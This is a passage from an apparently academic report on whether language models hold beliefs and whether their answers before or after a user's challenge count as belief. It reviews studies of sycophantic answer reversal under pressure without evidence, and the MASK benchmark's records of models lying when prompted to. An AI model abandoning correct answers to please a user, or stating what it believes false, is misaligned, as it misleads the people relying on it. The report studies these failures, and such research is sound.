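Whether belief explains anything can also be tested, because an idle notion would make no predictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief about that case. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

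logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The values of α and β can differ between questions but not between cases, while *z* can differ between cases but not between questions. The equation therefore requires the model to become more willing to test a patient as its belief that the patient is ill gets stronger.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also responded differently to equivalent instructions.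 For example, they required a higher probability when a decision was framed as a bet.

These results are good evidence that belief is a useful notion for capable models, at least in problems like these. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything, but that sceptic can no longer call the notion useless. A more important limitation for this report is that no user ever disputed an answer in the experiment.

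Shanahan rejects the sceptics' reading of his remark. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate, not making a claim about what models ultimately are. He thinks the word applies most naturally to a creature that finds something out and changes what it does and says. A person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can look, but a simple chatbot can't. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats this ability to check words against the world as central to belief in the fullest sense. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as developers give models images, web searches, code to run or a robot to control. By this standard, a model that responded to "I think it's Sydney" by looking up the capital would be much closer to having a belief than the one in transcript B, which had only the user's claim to respond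 to.

### The argument that there is no single belief

Even someone who accepts that belief could be a useful notion for models might deny that a model has any particular belief. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system believes a claim only if it treats the claim as true in every context in which its evidence is the same.
2. A chat model's answers, and the internal states behind them, change between contexts that contain the same evidence.
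3. So nothing counts as what the model believes.

The contexts being compared must contain the same evidence. Otherwise, anyone who changed their mind for a good reason would count as not having held the original belief. Transcript D therefore doesn't support the argument, because the user in it gave the model a reason to change its answer.

Most of the evidence that models vary comes from conversations in which users press them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that people rarely give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Over a 20-turn script, they appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a model can know anything, and exploited earlier concessions, but offered no evidence against the claim itself. They counted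 a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the true one, as the model does in transcript A.

Sokol and colleagues got every model they tested to back down. The newer models often resisted appeals to friendship, but they still backed down in response to arguments that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data. No model kept its claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. Sokol and colleagues expect that people often would, but they didn't test any people.

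There is also some evidence of variation inside models. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss work by Lampinen and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false. Where claims fall along this direction depends on the character the model is playing, which counts against the simple picture that the model first forms its own judgement and the character only affects the wording of its answer.

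This evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Sokol and colleagues ran each script five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any run, so their results show that a model can give way but not how often it does. They conclude only that the five claims don't work as core beliefs, which a believer protects because so much else depends on them. An ordinary belief can lack that protection. They also acknowledge that a model might be going along with the user without saying so.

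Some of the other variation researchers report may be a response to evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted a great deal after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4's were more vulnerable to reading and research. A person's beliefs should also change after reading if the material contains good reasons to change them.

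Requiring the same answer in every context is also very strict. Few human beliefs would meet this requirement, since people agree with a boss or a crowd about things they would deny at home. A weaker requirement, such as the same answer in most contexts, would allow that models believe some claims and not others, depending on how stable each answer is. Three other replies accept that a model's answers vary and try to show that it can still have beliefs.

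### Belief within a context

One reply is to drop the requirement that a belief stay the same across contexts and say only what the model believes in a given context. In transcript B, the model would believe that the capital is Canberra before the user objects and perhaps that it is Sydney afterwards, and there would be no further question about what it believes overall.

A second experiment by Smolin and Wilder gives this some support. They had two models each reason about a case in five separate attempts, and asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which attempt's reasoning they followed. But a model's answers after one attempt usually still helped to predict its answers after another, so some of the belief seems to belong to the weights, which all the conversations share.

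Beckmann and Butlin give a different reason for treating the conversation as the unit. They argue that if a chat model has a mind at all, a strong candidate for that mind is the model as it runs in one conversation. As the model processes each new word, it retrieves information it computed at earlier words, so its earlier states keep influencing what it writes. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line, and it continued to influence the words that followed. On this view, transcript B contains one believer that may have changed its mind, and a fresh context would contain a different believer.

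We can define contexts as narrowly as we like, but if every new message creates a new context with its own belief, the model automatically believes whatever it writes and could never be insincere. To avoid this, a belief must at least explain several different answers in the same context. Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions meet that standard. For transcript B, we could ask in separate copies of the conversation, after the apology, where the Australian parliament meets or which city's airport is nearest to the capital. If the answers all implied that Sydney is the capital, we would have a reason to say that the model now believes it. If they implied different cities, specifying the context wouldn't identify a belief. The same problem arises if different measurements taken at the same turn disagree, as Tran found for confidence.

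### Fragmented belief

Another reply is that one believer can hold conflicting beliefs in separate compartments. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations.

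Egan (2008), in *Seeing and Believing*, argues that a divided mind can be an advantage for believers who tend to accept what they see or hear before they check it. If a new belief immediately affected all the others, one bad source could do a lot of damage. In a divided mind, the damage is limited to some beliefs, and others can help correct the mistake.

On this view, the model in transcript B has two fragments. One represents Canberra as the capital and guides the model's answer when someone simply asks, while the other represents Sydney as the capital and guides its answer after a user has suggested Sydney. Unlike the view that belief is relative to a context, this implies that the model still believes Canberra is the capital while it writes "Sydney", although that belief isn't guiding its answer. Some trace of the belief should therefore be detectable in the activations or in answers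 to questions the user's remark didn't address.

The comparison with Lewis isn't perfect. He could hold inconsistent beliefs because he hadn't put them side by side, and he gave one up when he did. In transcript B, both cities are in the text the model is processing, and its apology refers to the conflict. An interpreter can also explain any pattern of answers afterwards by inventing enough fragments. The account is informative only if the interpreter specifies in advance which situations will bring out which answer.

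### Beliefs of the character

A third reply is that the beliefs belong to a character, not to the model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that a chatbot's instructions set a scene, like the opening of a play, and that the model continues the text as the character plausibly would. They say the underlying model has no beliefs, even simulated ones, though a character can appear to have them. Suppose a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup outputs "France are the champions." On this view, the output resembles what a well-informed person would have said in 2018, but it doesn't report a mistaken belief held by the model.

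The character needn't be settled when the conversation starts. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model is asked to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Unless the model writes the object down, it doesn't commit to one. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object several times, the model will sometimes name different objects. The character in transcript B could be similarly undecided. After the first answer, the text fits both a firm expert and an assistant who defers to users, and the model's reply to "I think it's Sydney" settles which.

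In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small model on 10,000 articles from an artificial encyclopedia. Some of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. The training data didn't show who had written which article. The model's own articles contradicted each other, but about two-thirds of them were consistent with an author who believed only one set. A probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. Andreas concludes that only the authors such a model imitates have beliefs, so it makes no sense to ask what the model as a whole believes about a claim on which they disagree.

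Developers train a modern assistant, unlike that toy model, to play one character most of the time. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that this character corresponds to a recognisable region of the model's activations and reappears across conversations. If the character is that stable, the claim that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra is almost as definite as the same claim about a person. But researchers have also found a direction in the activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and adjusting the activations along such directions changes the character. A user's objection might therefore push the model towards a more deferential character, with its own view of Australia's capital. Nobody could tell from the transcript whether the usual assistant had changed its mind or a different character had taken over.

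Asking a model to stop role-playing sometimes helps distinguish a role from a belief. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini the fictional roles from MASK, the honesty test on which Mythos 5.1 did badly. Gemini almost always dropped the role when they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about itself. But when they told it in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Instructions to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just following instructions. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about its identity. That belief may be unusually easy to change, since a model has little besides its training and instructions from which to learn what it is, whereas it has seen Australia's capital named in countless texts.

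Smith and colleagues warn that the beliefs of language models are much less stable, and depend much more on context, than those of people or animals. Researchers who test for lying often find out what a model believes in one conversation, then count a contradictory answer in another as a lie. This assumes the belief stayed the same. Even if the model in transcript B answered "Canberra" in every fresh context, that alone wouldn't prove it still believed this when it told the user "Sydney".

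## Follow-ups that give evidence and follow-ups that only press

A model may change its answer because it has learned something, in which case the later answer is what it now believes. The user in transcript D gave the model an argument, while the user in transcript B gave it only an opinion. But an opinion from someone who is likely to be right can also be a good reason to change one's mind, so we need to describe the difference between the two cases more exactly.

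A follow-up is evidence against an answer if the user is more likely to send it when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Anything else in the message that changes the answer is pressure. The same words can be either. For example, "You are wrong" is strong evidence against an answer about tungsten when a chemist sends it after checking a periodic table, but only pressure when a script sends it after every answer.

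### The case for the later answer

Someone who favours the later answer can argue that the model used more computation to produce it, had a chance to reflect, and gained information from the user's doubt.

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so it can do more computation on a problem by writing out steps before it answers. If "Are you sure?" leads it to work through a sum that it first answered without steps, the later answer is based on more computation. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro gained accuracy after that question. But a follow-up doesn't guarantee more work on the problem. The model in transcript B used its extra words to apologize, and many current models reason at length before their first answer, so the second can get less computation than the first.

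Reflection helps only if the model considers the question afresh. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then sent a second message asking for a final answer. In some versions the model could see its first answer, and in others they replaced it with "xx". The second message also reported either advice from another model or no advice.

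Gemma never changed its answer when it received no advice and its first answer was visible. Its confidence in that answer rose by about 0.21 on average, although it had received no new information. When its first answer was hidden, its average confidence hardly changed.

The effect seems to depend on the answer being the model's own. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, it switched about as often as when it couldn't see the answer (33.2% and 31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six other models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

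In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answers, so it wasn't simply copying, and a second look can catch an obvious mistake. On harder questions, however, merely having answered already makes the model more confident, which is what reflection is supposed to guard against.

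### How much a user's doubt should count

The third consideration, that the user's doubt is information, is sound for some users. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a believer should respond to it. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer, and the user challenges 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers held with that credence, 80 should be right, and the user will challenge 16 of them. The user will also challenge 12 of the 20 wrong ones. So 16 of the 28 challenged answers are right, and the model's credence after a challenge should be

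P(right | challenge) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57.

If the user challenges every answer, both rates are 1 and the result is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The challenge was certain, so it gives the model no reason to change its credence. If the selective user doesn't challenge an answer, the probability that it is right rises to 0.64 / 0.72, or about 0.89.

A credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right. The selective user is three times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one, so a challenge divides those odds by three, which leaves 4 to 3, or a credence of about 0.57. The model should still favour its first answer, but by the thresholds used for Ana and the library, it should now say "I think so, but I'm not certain" instead of asserting it flatly. On a question with two possible answers, switching to the other answer would be rational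 only if the user were more than four times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. If the model's credence were 0.99, the user would have to be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

A model can't look these rates up. In the experiments with scripted users, the challenge followed every answer and so carried no information, but the models couldn't detect this. A model that treated the script as an ordinary person could reasonably have lowered its confidence a little, and lowered it more for "I don't think so, are you sure?" than for "Are you sure?", since people who write the former probably have firmer doubts. So the effect of wording that Laban and colleagues measured isn't entirely due to pressure.

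Some patterns are hard to defend on any sensible estimate of the rates. For example, GPT-5.2 gave up more right answers when asked whether it was sure than when told it was wrong, even though a contradiction is normally at least as good a sign of an error as a question is.

Repeating a challenge should add little, because someone who has already objected will probably object again on the same grounds whether or not the answer is right. The selective user's first challenge divides the model's odds by three, which lowers its credence from 0.8 to 0.57. If this user repeats the objection 90% of the time when the answer is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right, the second challenge lowers the credence only to 0.54. A model that treated each repeat as fresh evidence would divide its odds by three every time, so its credence would fall to 0.31 after the second challenge and 0.13 after the third,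 and the user could talk it out of a right answer by sending the same message three times. The second challenge would count for more if the user had looked the answer up in the meantime, or if it came from another person who had worked on the question separately.

### Disagreement and higher-order evidence

Philosophers call this problem peer disagreement. In an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill. One concludes that each person owes $43, the other that each owes $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident and treat the two figures as about equally likely.

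The friend's figure is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether someone has reasoned well from the evidence they have, while the receipt is first-order evidence about the bill. "Are you sure?" can only be higher-order evidence, since it contains nothing about tungsten. The remark in transcript D that subtraction leaves out one of the ends is first-order evidence because it bears directly on how many numbers there are.

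Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule for the higher-order kind. After a disagreement, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right if such a disagreement arose. For two equally reliable friends, that is one half. Now suppose a model is right about 99% of capital cities and a user about 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the model is

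(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96.

So a believer can give equals equal weight without deferring to everyone who disagrees.

Kelly (2005) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that a person who reasoned correctly doesn't have to change her view because a peer made a mistake. On this view, the friend who did the sum correctly may keep her answer. The objection is that she can't tell from her own perspective which of them made the mistake, and her sum would feel just as convincing if it were wrong. A model that has produced a fluent first answer is in a similar position.

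Both sides can accept that the friends should check the bill with a calculator. A careful check also resolves the doubt raised by their disagreement, which mattered only as a sign that one of them might have made a mistake. This suggests that the argument for the later answer holds only if the model checks its work, because "Are you sure?" is a reason to check an answer, not to change it without checking. If the model works through the problem again, the result deserves more trust than the first answer, whether or not it is the same.

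### How models weigh opposing advice

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's response to advice with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Their second message told the model that an invented adviser, described as another model, had chosen the same option or the opposite one, and was right on a stated share of such questions, from 50% to 100%. On a question with two options, an ideal reasoner switches to the opposing answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its first answer. The table compares that threshold with Gemma's when Gemma couldn't see its first answer.

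| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The message told Gemma that the adviser was right 50% of the time and that 50% was chance, so the advice gave it no reason to change its answer. Gemma still usually switched when its confidence was below 0.77. Random sampling would explain some of those changes, but a model that favours an option at 0.7 shouldn't pick the other one most of the time. This is a very clear case of pressure changing a model's answer.

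Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues point out that sycophancy, in the sense of giving too much weight to whatever others think, would make a model overreact to both. They suggest that the models are especially sensitive to contradiction. Gemma still switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate or when its own confidence was lower.

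In an ordinary chat, the model can see its first answer, and the two biases work against each other. Opposing advice changed 85.0% of hidden answers but only 39.2% of visible ones. Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.30 below the Bayesian ideal for hidden answers and 0.09 above it for visible ones. It was closer for visible answers because the two errors largely offset each other. A model can therefore end up with roughly the right confidence without weighing evidence well.

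GPT-4o and a larger Gemma showed both biases, but a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. The message also attributed the advice to another model, not to a user, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more a model yields when the user holds the opposing view.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by presenting the same evidence in three ways. The first version gave only the evidence, the second added that a named person expected a certain outcome, and the third replaced that person with "I". The models estimated the probability of outcomes in unfinished conversations, judged the morality of actions in short stories, and predicted whether people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable.

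For GPT-4o-mini, a named person's opinion had an average effect equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to 58%, and attributing the opinion to the user raised that only to 60%. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, a named person's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's moved the probability to about 63%. A test that compared only the first and third versions would have found a similar amount of sycophancy in both models, even though most of GPT-4o-mini's shift would have occurred whoever held the opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, to about 54% in total.

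The comparison doesn't separate evidence from pressure perfectly. Atwell and colleagues expected the named person's opinion to cause some sycophancy too, since a user who mentions only one opinion may well share it. A user might also know more about the case than a stranger does, which would justify giving the user's opinion some extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They used these answers to calculate what the model should have concluded from the evidence, given its own estimates. When a model had already moved too far on the evidence alone, a user's opinion that pushed it further in the same direction necessarily increased its error. When the model had moved too little, the user's opinion usually reduced the error. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, these effects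 nearly cancelled out in one of the two main ways of asking for probabilities. Pressure can therefore bring a model to the credence that the evidence supports, but the model would have moved the same way if the user had been wrong.

### Whether later answers are more accurate

Even when a follow-up contains real evidence and no pressure, a model's second estimate can be worse than its first. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a random selection of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and recorded the probability that each model would classify the patient as diabetic. They then sent the remaining measurements in a second message and recorded the probability again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the real diagnosis less well than the first.

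They also calculated what the second probability should have been, given the model's first one and its estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The model's actual second probability typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this gap may come from poor estimates of those likelihoods, which are hard for anyone to judge. But poor estimates can't explain why the second probability was less accurate than the first, since that comparison doesn't use them.

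The models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't write out any reasoning, so the experiment is a poor guide to models that think before they answer. But it is evidence against the assumption that a later answer must be better because the model had more information by then.

A rational believer should also give up its least confident answers first. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were incorrect, then scoring from −1 to +1 how consistently they kept the answers they were more confident in. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama scored −0.89 on a set of obscure factual questions, so the more confident it had been in an answer, the more likely it was to abandon it. A reversal by GPT-4o is therefore a reasonable sign that it had little confidence in its first answer, but a reversal by Llama on those questions is close to a sign of the opposite.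 All the models kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) gave two small models about 3,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems and then sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. Gemini 1.5 Flash started at about 41% accuracy and fell as low as 30% under "Think again", 36% under "Are you sure?" and 29% under "You are wrong". Repeating the question nine times instead changed its accuracy by no more than 2.8 points. The follow-ups therefore caused most of the loss, though none of them contained any information about the problem.

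He and colleagues modelled these changes with a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Let *c* be the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and *d* the chance that a wrong answer turns right. If the accuracy at one turn is *A*, the accuracy at the next is

(1 − *c*) × *A* + *d* × (1 − *A*),

and after many turns it settles at *d* / (*c* + *d*).

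Suppose each follow-up turns 10% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. A model that starts with 80% right drops to 73% after one follow-up, while a model that starts with 20% right rises to 22%. After many follow-ups, both settle at about 33%. This is consistent with an otherwise puzzling result on a much harder test, where GPT-4.1-nano began with about 10% right and gained roughly 2 points under repeated follow-ups. It was guessing again on questions it had mostly got wrong.

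The long-run value doesn't depend on the model's first answer. If the chain described each question correctly, then after enough follow-ups the last answer would not depend on whether the first was right, and what the model knew at the start would no longer affect its answers. That would be a strong reason not to count the later answer as the model's belief in long arguments.

The chain probably doesn't describe individual questions well. It uses the same two rates for every problem, but models rarely change their answers to questions that are easy for them. Under "Think again", it matched overall accuracy at the tenth turn to within 4 points for both models, but it can match an average even when questions differ widely. Its long-run predictions also go well beyond the data. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", it predicts an eventual accuracy of 26%, about 10 points lower than anything He and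 colleagues observed. Both models are old and weak by current standards, and GPT-4o lost only about 3 points over five follow-ups on a general knowledge test.

### What developers ask of a challenged model

Developers' published norms for model behavior bear on what a later answer is meant to express. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under the Model Spec, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that models should be objective by default. Users may ask outright for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like.

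Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one. He quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The Decoder quotes an earlier version, in which OpenAI wanted the model to be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It should also be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so it may phrase disagreement gently but should not hide it.

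These norms require a model's stated confidence to follow its actual confidence, so it doesn't have to defend its first answer. After a challenge from the selective user, a model that started at 0.8 confidence should say it is now less sure. If it has reason to think the user challenges everything, it should sound as confident as before, and an apology would mislead the user.

If a model always followed these norms, its latest answer would report what it currently believed, even after an irrational change of mind. But 林 reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec. Instructions can bring behaviour somewhat closer to the norm. When Pal and colleagues told Llama to keep the beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the rest, its consistency score rose from 0.59 to 0.75 on one measure of confidence.

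### Transcripts B and D

In transcript D, the user pointed out that 10 to 12 contains three numbers. This would be good evidence even from a known liar, because the model can check it by counting. The model then recounted and reached the right total. If the recount produced the new answer, the change was a rational update, and the model now believes the answer is 41.

The transcript alone doesn't prove that the model changed its answer because of the argument, since a model that yields to any objection would also have written 41. A researcher could test this by having the user argue, wrongly, that subtraction leaves out both ends and the answer is therefore 42. A model that follows arguments should reject this one, and might find the correct answer, 41, in the process. If it accepts 42, it probably gave the correct answer in D only because the user objected.

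In transcript B, the user's opinion is weak evidence, since people often mistake Sydney for the capital because it is larger and better known. Suppose a user who disputes "Canberra" would name Sydney 90% of the time if Sydney were the capital and 30% of the time if it weren't. If the model starts with a credence of 0.99 in Canberra, its odds should fall from 99:1 to 33:1. Its credence would then be about 0.97, which gives it no good reason to sound doubtful, let alone reverse its answer.

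The model may have answered "Sydney" because it changed its mind irrationally, or it may still believe the capital is Canberra and have changed only what it says. The calculation doesn't rule out a change of belief, because beliefs formed under pressure still count as beliefs, and people often change theirs for bad reasons.

An interpretationist has some reason to prefer the second explanation, because it is easier to make sense of a believer who wants to be agreeable than one who drops a near certainty on a stranger's word. Kumaran and colleagues' results support the first explanation. The models they tested overreacted to opposing advice from another model, when there was no user's opinion to agree with, and the overreaction appeared in the probabilities as well as in the final choices. But those were the probabilities of the model's next words, so they may have shifted without any change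 in what the model took to be true.

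## Asking again without the pressure

To find out whether the model in transcript B still believes that the capital is Canberra, a researcher can ask again in a new conversation. Nobody has mentioned Sydney there, so the model can't be trying to agree with someone who did. This test depends on the assumption that an answer given without pressure is the best guide to what a model believes. The same assumption is the main reason for preferring the first answer to the later one.

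### The argument for the first answer

If a follow-up contains no evidence, the model's answers before and after it draw on the same information about the question, but only the second was exposed to pressure. Any difference between them is then more likely to come from the pressure than from anything the model knows. This supports counting "Canberra" as the model's belief in transcript B. The argument doesn't apply to transcript D, where the user supplied a reason.

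The argument's weakness is that the first answer was free of only one influence, the follow-up question. A system prompt may have told the model to sound confident, and training that rewards helpful-sounding replies may lead it to state an answer flatly with little basis for it. The question itself can also pressure the model, as in "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, found that objections placed before the model's answer to mathematics problems produced sycophancy in about 62% of cases, compared with 57% for objections placed after it.

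Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that this comparison was unfair, because among the weaker objections only the early version named a rival answer. Naming a rival answer made small open models adopt it 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both versions named one, the early objection had less effect than the late one in three of five tests. Whichever has more effect, a first answer counts as unpressured only if the question was neutral.

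Even neutral details of a question can affect how often a model gives up a right answer. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the answer's format from the follow-up to the question, with slightly different wording, one small Qwen model gave up right answers 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. Larger models may be steadier. Huang and Zhang asked about their moral stories in two ways, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these, so its two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. Without pressure, each model's total was within 6.6 points of 100%.

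### How often answers change by chance

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If someone asks it the same question twice in fresh contexts, it gives one of each answer, in either order, with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The two answers therefore differ 42% of the time even without pressure. With more than two possible answers, the chance of a difference is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each answer.

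The table gives this chance for three models that choose between two answers. It also gives the chance that several independent answers all agree, which matters for tests that treat agreement as a sign of belief.

| Probability of the usual answer | Two answers differ | Three answers agree | Five answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 42% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 97% | 95% |

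Chance alone can also make a model seem able to tell when it has made a mistake. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.7, so it starts with about 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it then draws a new answer to each question with the same probability, regardless of what the user said, it will abandon about 30% of its right answers and correct about 70% of its wrong ones, leaving its accuracy at about 70%.

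A study of reversals therefore has to measure how often answers change when the user doesn't object. If the first answer stays in the conversation, subtracting the 42% would be a mistake, because models tend to repeat an answer that is already there. The right comparison is a control like Huang and Zhang's, which leaves out only the objection. If 30% of answers change after the objection and 12% change in the control, the objection accounts for 18 percentage points.

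The study also needs several draws of both the first and second answers. Redrawing the first shows whether the answer in the transcript is the model's usual one. Always taking the most probable word removes the randomness, but Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that caves on 20% of draws will then appear never to cave. By the same reasoning, a model that caves on 60% of draws will appear to cave every time. Gupta and colleagues instead drew 20 answers to each question.

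Pressure also seems to have more effect on answers that a model was already unsure of, as measured by repeated draws. Huang and Zhang drew 21 verdicts on each moral story before applying any pressure. When a user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where at least four draws had gone against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect reached 91.7 points on the ten most evenly divided stories.

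But Sonnet 5 also moved by 17.5 points on the stories where all its draws had agreed. In one of these, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 draws and again in the control, then called it wrong after one sentence of disagreement. Sampling can't plausibly explain that reversal. The 21 matching draws are still compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other verdict, but they leave far less doubt than a single first answer does.

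### How MASK assigns a belief

MASK, the honesty test on which Mythos 5.1 did badly, uses repeated neutral questions to establish what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 prompts that give a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement in which the truth would be awkward. Most concern a fact that can be checked, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For these, the procedure has five steps:

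1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. Without the pressure prompt, and with only "You are a helpful assistant" as its system prompt, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times.
3. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, the model also answers two indirect questions about related details.
4. A second language model reads each reply and records which answer it commits to, if any. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
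5. If the neutral replies conflict or show that the model doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief". If they agree, that answer is the model's belief, and a pressured reply that contradicts it is a lie.

A reply given under pressure counts as honest if it matches the model's belief, even if that belief is false, and as evasive if it is noncommittal. Ren and colleagues measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts.

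For transcript B, the procedure would probably give the expected verdict. The model would name Canberra each time, perhaps also when asked where a visitor to parliament should fly, so "Sydney" would count as a lie. For transcript D, the procedure could give the wrong verdict. If the model made the same counting mistake every time, the procedure would treat 40 as its belief and the corrected answer, 41, as a lie. Ren and colleagues avoid such cases by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. A neutral answer can therefore show what a model believes under pressure only if the pressured conversation contains no good reason for the model to change its answer.

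The consistency check is also less strict than it looks. If the three neutral replies were independent draws, a model that gave its usual answer 70% of the time would pass 37% of the time, and the researchers would credit it with a belief. The two indirect questions help because they require the model to use the fact rather than just repeat it.

In the original test, in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models are now long out of date. Models trained with more computation were more accurate and passed the consistency check more often, but they also tended to lie more. Ren and colleagues then ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a case as a lie if the model lied in at least one run. The rate rose to 63.0% for GPT-4o and 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so in many situations the same model lied in some runs and not in others.

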